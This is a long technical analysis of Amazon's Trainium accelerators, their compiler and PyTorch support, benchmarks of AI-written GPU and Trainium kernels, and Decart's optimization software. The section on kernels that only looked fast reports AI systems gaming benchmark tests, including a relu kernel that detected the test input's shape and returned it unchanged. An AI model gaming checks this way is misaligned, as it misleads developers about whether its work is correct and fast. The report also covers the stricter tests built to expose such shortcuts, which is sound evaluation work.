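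The tensor engine is a systolic array, a 128-by-128 grid of small multipliers. Each multiplier first stores one number from the first matrix. Numbers from the second matrix then enter at one edge and pass from neighbor to neighbor. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its stored one and adds the product to a running total, which moves on through the grid. The chip therefore fetches each passing number once and uses it in 128 multiplications.

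Each core also has two memories of its own. The larger, SBUF, holds 32 megabytes of working data on Trainium3, and PSUM holds 2 megabytes of running totals. SBUF is about 20 times as fast as the chip's main memory, according to AWS's *NKI Programming Model*. Software has to start every transfer into and out of SBUF, as on Meta's MTIA.

Suppose a Trainium3 chip has to compute `relu(x @ w)` for two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The tensor engine accepts at most a 128 by 128 piece of one matrix and a 128 by 512 piece of the other, so the software has to cut the work into 65,536 steps. A good plan gives each of the eight cores 1,024 columns of w. These columns fill half of the core's SBUF, so the core can load them once and keep them there.

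The core then works through x in bands of 128 rows. Transfer engines copy a band from main memory into SBUF. The tensor engine loads a 128 by 128 piece of the band into its grid and streams the matching pieces of w past it, and PSUM adds each result to its running totals. The grid needs the piece of x transposed, or turned on its side, which takes the chip time unless the software has stored x that way. After 64 pieces, the totals for the band are complete. The scalar engine reads them from PSUM, applies relu and writes them to SBUF as 16-bit numbers, and a transfer engine copies them to main memory. By then the tensor engine is working on the next band.

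Each step takes 512 clock cycles, so at 2.4 billion cycles a second the whole multiplication takes at least 1.7 milliseconds. The plan moves 1.2 gigabytes to the cores, which takes 0.25 milliseconds and can happen in the background. If the software fetched both pieces from main memory for every step, it would move 10.7 gigabytes, which would take 2.2 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. On a GPU, the caches would handle some of those repeated reads.

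Attention in many models multiplies vectors of 64 numbers, which occupy only half of the grid's 128 rows. A developer who chose 64 because it runs well on a GPU may get half the expected speed on Trainium, with no error message.

Nvidia has been moving in the same direction. In *AWS Challenger*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) note that Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, then hardware for moving tiles, then a separate memory for running totals. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory speed with small transfers, but Nvidia's GPUs could not. Explicit control over data can therefore make a chip faster if its software uses that control well.

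### The generations

| Chip | Available from | Peak in 16-bit (trillion operations a second) | Peak in 8-bit | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | 2022 | 184 | 184 | 32 GB | 0.8 TB/s |
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |
| Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | Not announced | Not announced | About 288 GB | About 24 TB/s |

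The figures for the second and third generations come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Trainium3 reaches 2.52 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic because it has eight grids of 16,384 multipliers, each of which can do four multiplications and four additions per cycle. The multipliers reach that rate only with a number format described in AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, in which each number has 8 or 4 bits and every group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. For models that stay in 16-bit numbers, Trainium3 does arithmetic barely faster than Trainium2.

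Amazon also sells linked groups of chips, which it calls UltraServers. NAND Research's *Research Note* repeats Amazon's claim that a Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of its predecessor. Each chip is about twice as fast, and the rest of the gain comes from linking 144 chips instead of 64.

Amazon's first targets for Trainium4, set in December 2025, were six times Trainium3's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, three times its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and four times its memory speed. A year later, at Amazon's re:Invent conference in Las Vegas, AWS chief executive Matt Garman raised the 4-bit figure to ten times and the memory figure to five times, according to Haranas's *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026). The tenfold gain is smaller than it sounds because Trainium3 runs 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Up to 1,152 of the new chips will work as one linked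 group, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). That is eight times as many as in a Trainium3 UltraServer.

The other new system at re:Invent, Trainium3SR, is for inference. As Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, Trainium3 processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and a second chip generates the answer. The second chip keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory that processors normally have only in small amounts. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

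Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). If each parameter takes up one byte and the system produces one token at a time, writing 2,200 tokens a second requires reading 121 terabytes a second, equal to the combined main-memory bandwidth of 25 Trainium3 chips. Amazon has released Trainium3SR only as a limited preview, so few customers have been able to check the speed.

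### Nvidia's link in Amazon's racks

Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in a rack, and NVLink Fusion lets other companies build it into their own chips. Amazon says this will let it put GPU servers and Trainium servers in racks of the same design. Nvidia says Amazon will also be able to deploy its chips faster by using Nvidia's existing suppliers and parts.

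RTTNews's suggestion that the link could attract developers whose models fit into the CUDA ecosystem seems doubtful, because NVLink only carries data between chips and will not make a CUDA kernel run on Trainium4. It could help a customer split a job between the two kinds of chip, but that customer would still need software for both. Amazon would also depend on Nvidia for part of a system meant to compete with Nvidia's. It is unclear how much Amazon will use the link, because the Trainium4 figures from re:Invent that 凤凰网 reports are for NeuronLink, Amazon's own connection.

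### The Neuron compiler and NKI

Neuron is Amazon's software kit for Trainium. Its compiler turns a model's graph into one file of instructions for all the engines and transfers. As in the `relu(x @ w)` example above, it has to decide how to cut the matrices, what to keep in SBUF, and which engine does what. Each engine works through its own list of instructions, so the compiler also inserts signals that make one engine wait for another's results. People who don't write their own kernels depend on this compiler for nearly all of their models' speed.

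For several years, the compiler was awkward to use from PyTorch. AWS counts three separate PyTorch packages: one from 2019 for Inferentia, one from 2022 for later chips, and TorchNeuron, which it dates to 2025. The 2022 package used Google's PyTorch/XLA and shared the problems TPU users had with it. According to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026), researchers had to add XLA commands throughout their code and learn special functions for splitting a model among chips. In June 2025, AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) still listed `torch.compile` as unsupported, along with DDP and FSDP, PyTorch's standard tools for training on many chips.

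In September 2024, AWS (2024) released a test version of the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), its first official kernel language for developers who wanted more speed than the compiler gave them. NKI kernels look like Python. The programmer loads tiles into SBUF, calls the tensor engine's multiply instruction and stores the result. The programmer also decides where data sits on the chip, a choice Triton leaves to its compiler, and chooses which matrix stays in the grid and which moves through it. The compiler still handles the signals between engines.

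Amazon declared NKI stable in April 2026. The same release included a simulator that runs NKI kernels on an ordinary processor, according to Softprom's *AWS Neuron SDK 2.29.0*, so programmers can now test a kernel without renting a Trainium chip. That helps newcomers, who could always learn CUDA on a gaming PC. However, NKI kernels run only on Amazon's chips, so a company that leaves CUDA by writing hundreds of them becomes locked in to Amazon instead of Nvidia.

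### TorchNeuron

TorchNeuron, in public beta since October 2026, works much like Google's TorchTPU. A developer replaces the device name "cuda" with "neuron", though programs that use PyTorch's newer device-neutral commands don't need this change. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, PyTorch's normal mode, `torch.compile`, DDP, FSDP and the main Hugging Face libraries all work. That page and a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), also describe the limits.

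| Part of the program | What happens on Trainium | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model in standard PyTorch | It runs | Change the device name |
| Operation that Amazon hasn't implemented | In normal mode it runs on the server's ordinary processor, with a warning. Under `torch.compile`, compilation fails by default | Find the operation and replace it |
| Hand-written CUDA kernel | It doesn't run | Rewrite it in NKI or use standard PyTorch operations |
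| New NKI kernel in a model to be trained | PyTorch can't work out the corrections to the parameters by itself | Write a second kernel for that step |
| Inputs of many different lengths | Each new length needs another compilation | Pad the inputs to a few fixed lengths |
| 64-bit decimal numbers | They become 32-bit | Check that the results are still accurate enough |
| Serving a model to users | Amazon's plugins for vLLM handle the models they support | For other models, write the serving software |

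Running an operation on the ordinary processor lets a program continue, but it can be very slow because the data has to leave the accelerator and come back each time. A developer who ignores the warnings may conclude that Trainium itself is slow.

Padding makes the chip do unnecessary arithmetic. If a server accepts prompts of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and a user sends 1,100, the prompt is padded to 2,048 and 46% of the positions the chip processes are empty. Allowing more lengths reduces this waste but requires more compilations. According to AWS, Trainium3's hardware can handle changing shapes, so Amazon could fix this with software alone.

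TorchNeuron's version of `torch.compile` also bypasses TorchInductor and its Triton kernels, so Amazon gets little direct benefit from the work chipmakers and PyTorch's developers have put into Triton. It has to achieve the same speedups in its own compiler. TorchNeuron works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3, so customers on older chips must keep using the older package.

Amazon publishes TorchNeuron's code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change it, and accepts outside contributions. It has also open-sourced NKI's compiler. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Amazon planned to open-source the compiler for whole models in a later phase. Until then, outsiders can add a missing operation or write a faster kernel, but if that compiler makes a bad decision about a whole model, they have to wait for Amazon to fix it.

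Chen and Patel tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks around its release. They liked it, and they preferred Amazon's profiler, the tool that shows where a program spends its time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. But they ran into a couple of bugs, and in October they judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Five weeks later, Chen and other colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that software for Trainium was no longer a "humongous challenge". The October judgment is probably closer to what most customers will experience, because the November article is about inference on a system that Amazon's engineers had prepared.

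Amazon is working quickly to fix the faults, so a list of missing features compiled in October 2026 could be out of date within months. Amazon uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automatic testing, according to Chen and Patel, and has hired the engineer who led Google's equivalent project for TPUs. *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Hundt, 2026) describes a testing process driven by AI agents.

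### Speed in expert hands

Well-written software can use nearly all of the chip. At re:Invent in 2025, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic presented kernels for Claude that kept Trainium3's tensor engine 90% busy. That figure is for individual kernels, so Anthropic's MFU for a whole model must be lower.

The best public comparison with Nvidia is AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real sessions of AI coding agents. Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The advantage varies a lot with the settings. In a comparison described in EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), it was only 4%, and Nvidia's system started its answers sooner. Chen and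 colleagues found that Trainium3 was cheaper at every speed than all the other chips they had tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin.

Trainium3 did this with about a sixth of the GB300's peak rate in 4-bit arithmetic, so its advantage comes from a low cost per chip and from software that uses the chip well. SemiAnalysis divides performance by its estimate of what the chips cost to own and run, but AWS customers pay the rent that Amazon sets, so their performance per dollar may differ. The results also cover a popular open model that Amazon had strong reason to tune. They show what Trainium3 can do after experts have worked on it, but a customer can infer little from them about how its own model would run on the first day.

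### Who uses Trainium

Anthropic is by far the best-known user of Trainium. Amazon built it a cluster called Project Rainier, whose main site is in Indiana, and announced in October 2025 that the cluster was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Claude now runs on more than twice as many. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its customers and to produce answers during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks.

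Both of these jobs are inference, which suits Trainium better than research does. A company that serves a model runs the same operations for months, so it can write a few dozen excellent kernels and keep using them. A researcher changes the model every few days, and each change may need an operation Amazon hasn't implemented or a tensor shape the compiler handles badly. Chen and Patel say Trainium has historically fallen short in research for this reason.

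OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, on Trainium3 and Trainium4. In the same announcement, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Like Anthropic, OpenAI therefore had reasons to choose the chip besides its price and speed. The agreement is also weaker evidence than Anthropic's use, because it is a promise to use the chips, and one of them, Trainium4, doesn't exist yet.

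Smaller early users of Trainium3 include the Japanese AI company Karakuri, the music startup SplashMusic and Decart itself, according to RTTNews. The speech recognition company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2, but only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) reports that more than 30 customers used TorchNeuron before its public release.

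Amazon's chip business has passed $25 billion in annualized revenue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AWS Trainium3SR splits inference to beat the memory wall* (2026). Amazon's totals for this business have included its Graviton general-purpose processors and Nitro networking cards, so Trainium's revenue is probably well below $25 billion. Much of that revenue must come from Anthropic, given how many Trainium chips it uses. Demand for Nvidia's chips on AWS is still growing. Garman said at re:Invent that AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to Haranas.

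### Complaints from smaller customers

Amazon's internal documents have been much less favorable to Trainium than its announcements. According to documents Business Insider reported on in May 2024, AWS customers used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in 2023. The documents listed gaps in compatibility with CUDA among the reasons for slow adoption.

In November 2025 Business Insider described another document, from July 2025, with complaints from named customers. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had found that both Trainium and Trainium2 performed worse than Nvidia's H100. It also complained of very limited access to Trainium2 and frequent interruptions. Stability AI, which makes image generators, had found Trainium2 slower to respond than the H100 and therefore less competitive on cost. Two users in Southeast Asia, Typhoon and AI Singapore, had got better value from Nvidia's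 GPUs than from Inferentia2. Amazon replied that Cohere's feedback was no longer current and named other customers who had good results.

The complaints are credible because Amazon recorded them for its own use and had no reason to make its chips look bad. They also match the June 2025 release notes, published a month before the document, which still listed `torch.compile` and FSDP as missing. A startup with an ordinary PyTorch codebase would therefore have had to rewrite parts of it and accept whatever speed the compiler gave.

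Amazon has since dealt with much of this. Trainium3 has nearly twice Trainium2's speed in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.7 times its memory speed, NKI is stable, and the missing PyTorch features are now available. A startup that repeated Cohere's test today would very likely get a better result. Better software can't solve the problem of access, however. If Anthropic and OpenAI take most of the chips Amazon can make, a small customer may have trouble renting enough of them at any price.

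### What the large users prove

Anthropic has shown that a company can run some of the world's most heavily used models on Trainium without CUDA. It could do this because its engineers write kernels for several kinds of chip and Amazon's chip designers work closely with it. Its computing bill is also so large that, as the payback arithmetic for large buyers would suggest, the cost of those engineers hardly matters. A company that rents a few dozen accelerators has none of these advantages.

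TorchNeuron makes it easier for such a company to get a model running. But Deepgram's months of tuning suggest that running a model cheaply on Trainium2 was still hard, even for a company with specialized engineers. A better test would be for a customer with no kernel engineers to move an existing model to Trainium3 with TorchNeuron and compare the total cost, including staff time, with the cost of renting Nvidia's GPUs. The 30 early customers may be able to provide that comparison, but so far Amazon's best figures come from models that experts tuned by hand.

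## Kernels written by AI models, 2025 to 2026

Few of Amazon's customers employ experts who can tune kernels by hand, but AI models can now do some of that work. If a model can write fast kernels for any chip, switching chips becomes easier for every customer, including those who want to leave Trainium. Decart's engineers and software might then be worth less to Amazon, because anyone could get similar results from a general-purpose model. But they might be worth more if models still need experts' methods and tests to produce fast kernels.

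### How the loop works

A model that writes a kernel in a single attempt has only its training and the prompt to go on. Many newer systems give it tools and let it work in a loop:

1. The model writes a kernel.
2. A compiler translates the kernel for the chip or returns an error.
3. A test program runs the kernel on random inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted version, usually PyTorch's, allowing small differences for rounding.
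4. If the results match, the program times the kernel on the chip.
5. The model reads the errors, wrong results or timings and writes another version.

Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *NKI-Agent*, built a loop of this kind at AWS, without the timing step, for NKI, Amazon's kernel language. In one example, the agent had to multiply two matrices. Its first kernel called a function, `nl.matmul`, that doesn't exist in NKI, and the compiler's error message named the right one. The second kernel used the right function on tiles whose dimensions didn't match. The third, which transposed one matrix and added a loop, compiled but gave wrong numbers. The fourth added up the partial results in PSUM, Trainium's memory for running totals, and passed.

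### KernelBench

In *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this skill, models must replace 250 pieces of PyTorch code with faster kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations, and 50 are whole neural networks. The score, fast_p, is the percentage of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch (p = 1) on fewer than 20% of the tasks in a single attempt. Ten rounds of feedback raised the score on the sequences from 36% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

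*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on the same tasks in May 2026, with five attempts per task and no feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best.

| Tasks | Faster than PyTorch, best model of early 2025 | Faster than PyTorch, GPT-5.5 | Correct, GPT-5.5 | Average speed relative to PyTorch, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 12% | 52% | 99% | 0.90 |
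| Sequences | 36% | 65% | 99% | 0.85 |
| Whole models | 12% | 32% | 96% | 0.92 |

The comparison between the years is rough because the newer models had five attempts instead of one, but also faced stricter tests and a faster version of PyTorch.

Models now write correct kernels much more reliably than fast ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct kernels for 99% of the sequences, but its kernels ran at only 0.65 times PyTorch's speed. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) includes a matrix multiplication kernel by GPT-5 that was correct in every test but ran at a fifth of the baseline's speed.

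GPT-5.5's kernels are useful even with an average below 1, because a developer can use them where they are faster, which is about half the time, and keep PyTorch's elsewhere. PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU is also very hard to beat, because it calls libraries that Nvidia has tuned for years. A kernel of the same quality would be more useful on a chip with weaker libraries.

### Kernels that only looked fast

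In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Users soon found that one kernel with a reported speedup of 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. The system had found a flaw in the test program. Memory left over from the reference calculation still held the right answer, so a kernel could pass without computing it. Sakana AI apologized, revised its claims and later that year published a stricter benchmark.

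Models still exploit tests in this way. KernelBench originally drew its inputs from between 0 and 1, and relu leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a relu kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a 374-fold speedup. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A fake relu fails on negative numbers. These hidden tests revealed shortcuts on 11.6% of the problems.

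Weak baselines distorted the averages more than fake kernels did. KernelBench had timed PyTorch in its default 32-bit mode. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have also had a much faster mode for matrix multiplication, which a programmer can turn on with one line of code, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by turning it on. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch too, GPT-5.5's average speedup on the sequences fell from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85.

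Short timing runs and loose checks also make a kernel look better than it is. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter setup for KernelBench's whole-model tasks, with 128 timed runs instead of 10 and a permitted error of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. None of these changes tests whether a kernel works on inputs of other shapes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept the shapes fixed on purpose, since specializing for a shape is a legitimate way to gain speed. A company that serves prompts that vary in length would still have to test other shapes itself.

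### Kernels in use at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gave early evidence that the method could bring practical gains outside benchmarks. It keeps a population of programs, uses Gemini models to change them, scores the results and builds on the best. Google used it to improve the rule that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini on TPUs. Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve half of the matrix shapes they had collected and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel for GPUs by 32%.

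A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall means this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Speeding up one kernel therefore lowers a customer's bill only slightly, and bringing down the cost of a whole model requires improving dozens of them. Google says the work took days instead of months of engineers' time, which makes it more realistic to improve dozens.

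### Tests on Trainium

Google's engineers know TPUs well and had good kernels to start from. Trainium is a harder test because models were trained on so little code for it. Ouyang and colleagues found that CUDA made up only about 0.07% of one large collection of public code used for training, and Tang and colleagues estimate that there is about 300 times less training data for NKI, Amazon's language for Trainium kernels, than for CUDA.

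The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 show the effect most clearly. On Nvidia's GPUs, with five attempts per task and no feedback, it wrote correct kernels for 75% of KernelBench's single operations and more than 90% of the other tasks. On Trainium, Tang and colleagues gave it one attempt at each of 150 similar tasks, many adapted from KernelBench, and it solved 6%. At that rate, five independent attempts per task would still solve only about 27%.

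Opus 4.8 solved 77.3% of the tasks when it had up to ten rounds of feedback from the compiler and the test program, including 74% of the hardest tasks, which are large components such as a transformer layer. Part of this gain came from a better prompt with templates for different shapes of data. A small open model got 14% in a single attempt, more than twice Opus's 6%, so Opus was probably failing on details such as function names rather than on the design of the kernels. Feedback fixes such mistakes quickly. Thin training data is therefore a smaller obstacle than it appears from the 6% score, at least for correctness. Tang and colleagues measured only correctness, and they used the first generation of Trainium and an older version of Neuron.

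Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AccelOpt*, tested speed. Their benchmark, NKIBench, consists of 14 Trainium kernels from real language models. It avoids the problem of weak baselines by comparing each kernel with the best time the hardware allows:

**best time = the longest of (bytes to move / memory speed), (matrix arithmetic / tensor engine's peak) and (other arithmetic / combined peak of the vector and scalar engines)**

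The engines and the transfers can run at the same time, so the slowest of the three sets the limit. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices on Trainium3 requires about 1.7 milliseconds of matrix arithmetic and less than 0.1 milliseconds of necessary transfers, so a kernel that took 3.4 milliseconds would score 50%.

AccelOpt begins each round with six versions of a kernel. For each version, a planner model reads measurements of how the kernel uses the chip and proposes 12 changes. An executor model writes two kernels for each proposal, which makes 144 new kernels. The system tests and times them on Trainium chips and keeps the best to start the next round. A summarizer model describes what made some kernels faster or slower, and the planner reads these notes in the next round. After 16 rounds, the system has tried 2,304 versions.

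In one case, measurements showed that the chip was spending its time on memory rather than arithmetic. The planner traced this to a loop that transposed the same block of a matrix 16 times. The executor moved the transposition out of the loop, and the summarizer recorded the general lesson that a kernel should reuse results already computed.

AccelOpt raised the average score from 49% to 61% on the first Trainium and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. Amazon's compiler had produced most of the starting kernels, so it was leaving about half of the chip's speed unused on these tasks, and open models recovered part of that without expert advice about the hardware. Amazon's tutorial offers three human-written versions of a kernel from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and the best reaches 52.7%. AccelOpt started from the slowest, at 28.4%, and reached 54.6%. This is good evidence that AccelOpt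 matches competent human work, but not that it matches Anthropic's kernel engineers, because a tutorial kernel isn't necessarily the best an expert can do.

One of the cheaper setups cost $117 in model fees for all 14 kernels, or about $8 each, and made them 1.23 times as fast on average. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for kernels gave a similar speedup for $5,807. At these prices, model fees are a very small part of the cost of moving to another chip.

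AccelOpt gained little on kernels that already ran at more than 80% of the limit. It also failed on a small matrix multiplication whose shared dimension of 64 left half of the tensor engine's grid empty. Each of its kernels runs on one core and doesn't communicate with other chips, so AccelOpt is no substitute for Nvidia's NCCL.

Models also have trouble writing kernels for chips less common than Nvidia's. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) extended KernelBench's approach to Huawei's accelerators and Google's TPUs, and models did much worse on both than on Nvidia's GPUs. A year later, Claude Code's Triton kernels in *KernelGenBench* were correct but uneven in speed, which showed that the gap was now in speed rather than correctness. Agents with more freedom to run tests got more kernels right but were expensive to run.

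### Moving CUDA code to AMD

Porting involves converting existing CUDA code as well as writing new kernels from PyTorch descriptions. In early 2026 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had moved an entire CUDA backend to AMD's ROCm in 30 minutes. According to *Claude Code Ports NVIDIA CUDA to AMD ROCm in 30 Minutes*, the only real problem was a difference in how the two platforms arrange data. Wccftech, in *The Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA CUDA Backend to ROCm*, doubted that this would work for complex kernels. The job was also far easier than a port to Trainium would be, because AMD's HIP closely copies CUDA.

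Meta now uses agents for such conversions in production. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how AMD's tool converts most of the code and agents then compile the result, read the error messages and fix the code until it builds. If AMD has no equivalent for a little-used CUDA library, the agents can write a substitute. Making the converted code fast remains difficult. For instance, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 may use AMD's chip inefficiently.

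A program can therefore build and give correct results but still be too slow to be worth running. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026), on a data library for particle physics, reports that a direct port of a well-tuned CUDA kernel can run 5 to 10 times slower on AMD's GPUs. The library's developers closed the gap with a few reusable techniques, including splitting kernels instead of fusing them, which is the opposite of the usual advice. An agent might find this technique if it timed its kernels, but not if it stopped when the tests passed.

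Anthropic has made the boldest claims. In July 2026 its co-founder Tom Brown told an AMD conference that one engineer had set Claude to work on AMD's MI355X over a weekend. According to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, one of Anthropic's leading models was running on the chip by Monday, and its speed had kept climbing all weekend. Downing's account of a three-day port comes from Anthropic's presentations to investors before its stock market listing. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that the port performed at a usable level, which may be well below the chip's best.

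Anthropic sells the model that did the work, and James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that AMD has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Both companies therefore had reasons to present the work favorably. But Anthropic is committing to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, which would be a very expensive mistake if it couldn't get its models to run well on them. The claim that Claude greatly shortened the work is believable, but it is much less clear how much work remained after the three days.

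### How quickly models are improving

Many of these experiments used models that are already out of date. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, has tested newer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

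METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with the newer Fable 5 as assistants. Participants were randomly assigned one of the two models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and such scripts are far more common in training data than NKI kernels. Still, if a new model nearly halves the time an engineer needs, 2025 estimates of switching costs are probably much too high.

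### What happens to the value of experts

Lower switching costs would matter most to small buyers. If agents cut the cost of the invented port to chip B from $2 million to $200,000, a company that spends $1 million a year would recover the expense in 16 months instead of 13 years. This assumes the company can tell whether the new kernels are correct and fast, and the history of fake speedups suggests that many companies couldn't. A chipmaker or cloud provider can check them once for all its customers.

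Amazon's purchase could help it get the expertise that AI models still need to write good kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes entries to a contest for kernels on Nvidia's B200. Some came from agents that worked alone and others from agents guided by experts, who supplied good reference kernels, ideas for what to optimize and knowledge of how people would use the kernels. The guided agents won on all five operations. AccelOpt worked without such advice, but it needed sound starting kernels, reliable tests and detailed measurements from the chip. In both cases, the system around the model did much of what a kernel expert used to do, but somebody with expertise had to build that system.

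Decart's engineers are therefore probably worth more to Amazon for their methods and tests than for any finished kernels, which a better model could soon replace. Their knowledge may be most useful when a new chip such as Trainium4 arrives, because no model will have been trained on code that uses its new features. But Nvidia can use the same models to improve its own kernels, and an agent that makes it easy to move code from CUDA to NKI can also make it easy to move it back. Amazon would then have to keep its customers through price and speed, because its software would lock them in no more than Nvidia's would.

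## Decart's optimization software, 2023 to 2026

Decart sold optimization software before it showed the public any of its models. Dean Leitersdorf, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the Technion in Israel, founded the company in September 2023 with his younger brother Orian and Moshe Shalev, who had spent 13 years in the military intelligence unit 8200. According to Contrary Research, which profiles startups, they kept the company secret at first and sold cloud providers and AI laboratories licenses for software that made better use of GPUs. The income helped pay for Decart's own models.

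The first of these, Oasis, appeared in October 2024. It is a world model that generates an environment one frame at a time in response to what the user does. Players could explore an imitation of Minecraft that had no game engine. Decart's *The most efficient AI lab in the world*, a company history, lists a million users in the first 72 hours. Oasis ran on Nvidia's H100s. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Decart said two months after the release that its optimization product was bringing in "millions in revenue" and that the company was profitable.

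Decart's other line of models edits live video. Mirage, from July 2025, redrew a stream in another style, and its successor, Lucy, can also change a person's clothes or replace an object. Dina reports that Amazon is buying only the software that makes these models fast, not any of the models themselves.

Live video is an unusually hard test of such software. Lucy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in several passes, each of which runs the whole network. At Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025, Orian Leitersdorf said that ordinary video models take two to three minutes to make a ten-second clip, according to an automatic transcript by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To keep up with live video, a model has to be 12 to 18 times faster. At 30 frames a second the model has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and it can't process many frames together because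 the camera hasn't recorded the later ones yet.

Delays that hardly matter elsewhere then become serious. Suppose each frame needs four passes through 40 layers, with ten kernels in each layer. A delay of 5 microseconds between kernels would add up to 8 milliseconds per frame, about a quarter of the time available. An offline generator that processes hundreds of frames at once would lose those 8 milliseconds only once for the whole batch.

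### What Decart has disclosed

DOS sits between the model and the chip. According to Decart's product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, it tunes the kernels, the compilers and the runtime, which is the software that starts kernels and manages memory while a model runs. In May 2026 Decart announced DOS 2.0 for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and said it also covers "hardware-aware model design". Most of the technical detail about DOS comes from announcements of new versions of Lucy.

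Decart mentions kernel fusion more often than any other technique. Suppose a model has 100 megabytes of intermediate results, and has to multiply every number by a scale factor and then replace the negative ones with zero. Two separate kernels would each read 100 megabytes from memory and write 100 megabytes back. Moving those 400 megabytes takes 82 microseconds at Trainium3's memory speed. A fused kernel does the same arithmetic but reads and writes each number only once, so it moves 200 megabytes in 41 microseconds.

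The saving can be just as large when one of the operations is a matrix multiplication. In an example from AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX*, fusing a multiplication with the next step cuts the traffic from about 176 megabytes to about 88.

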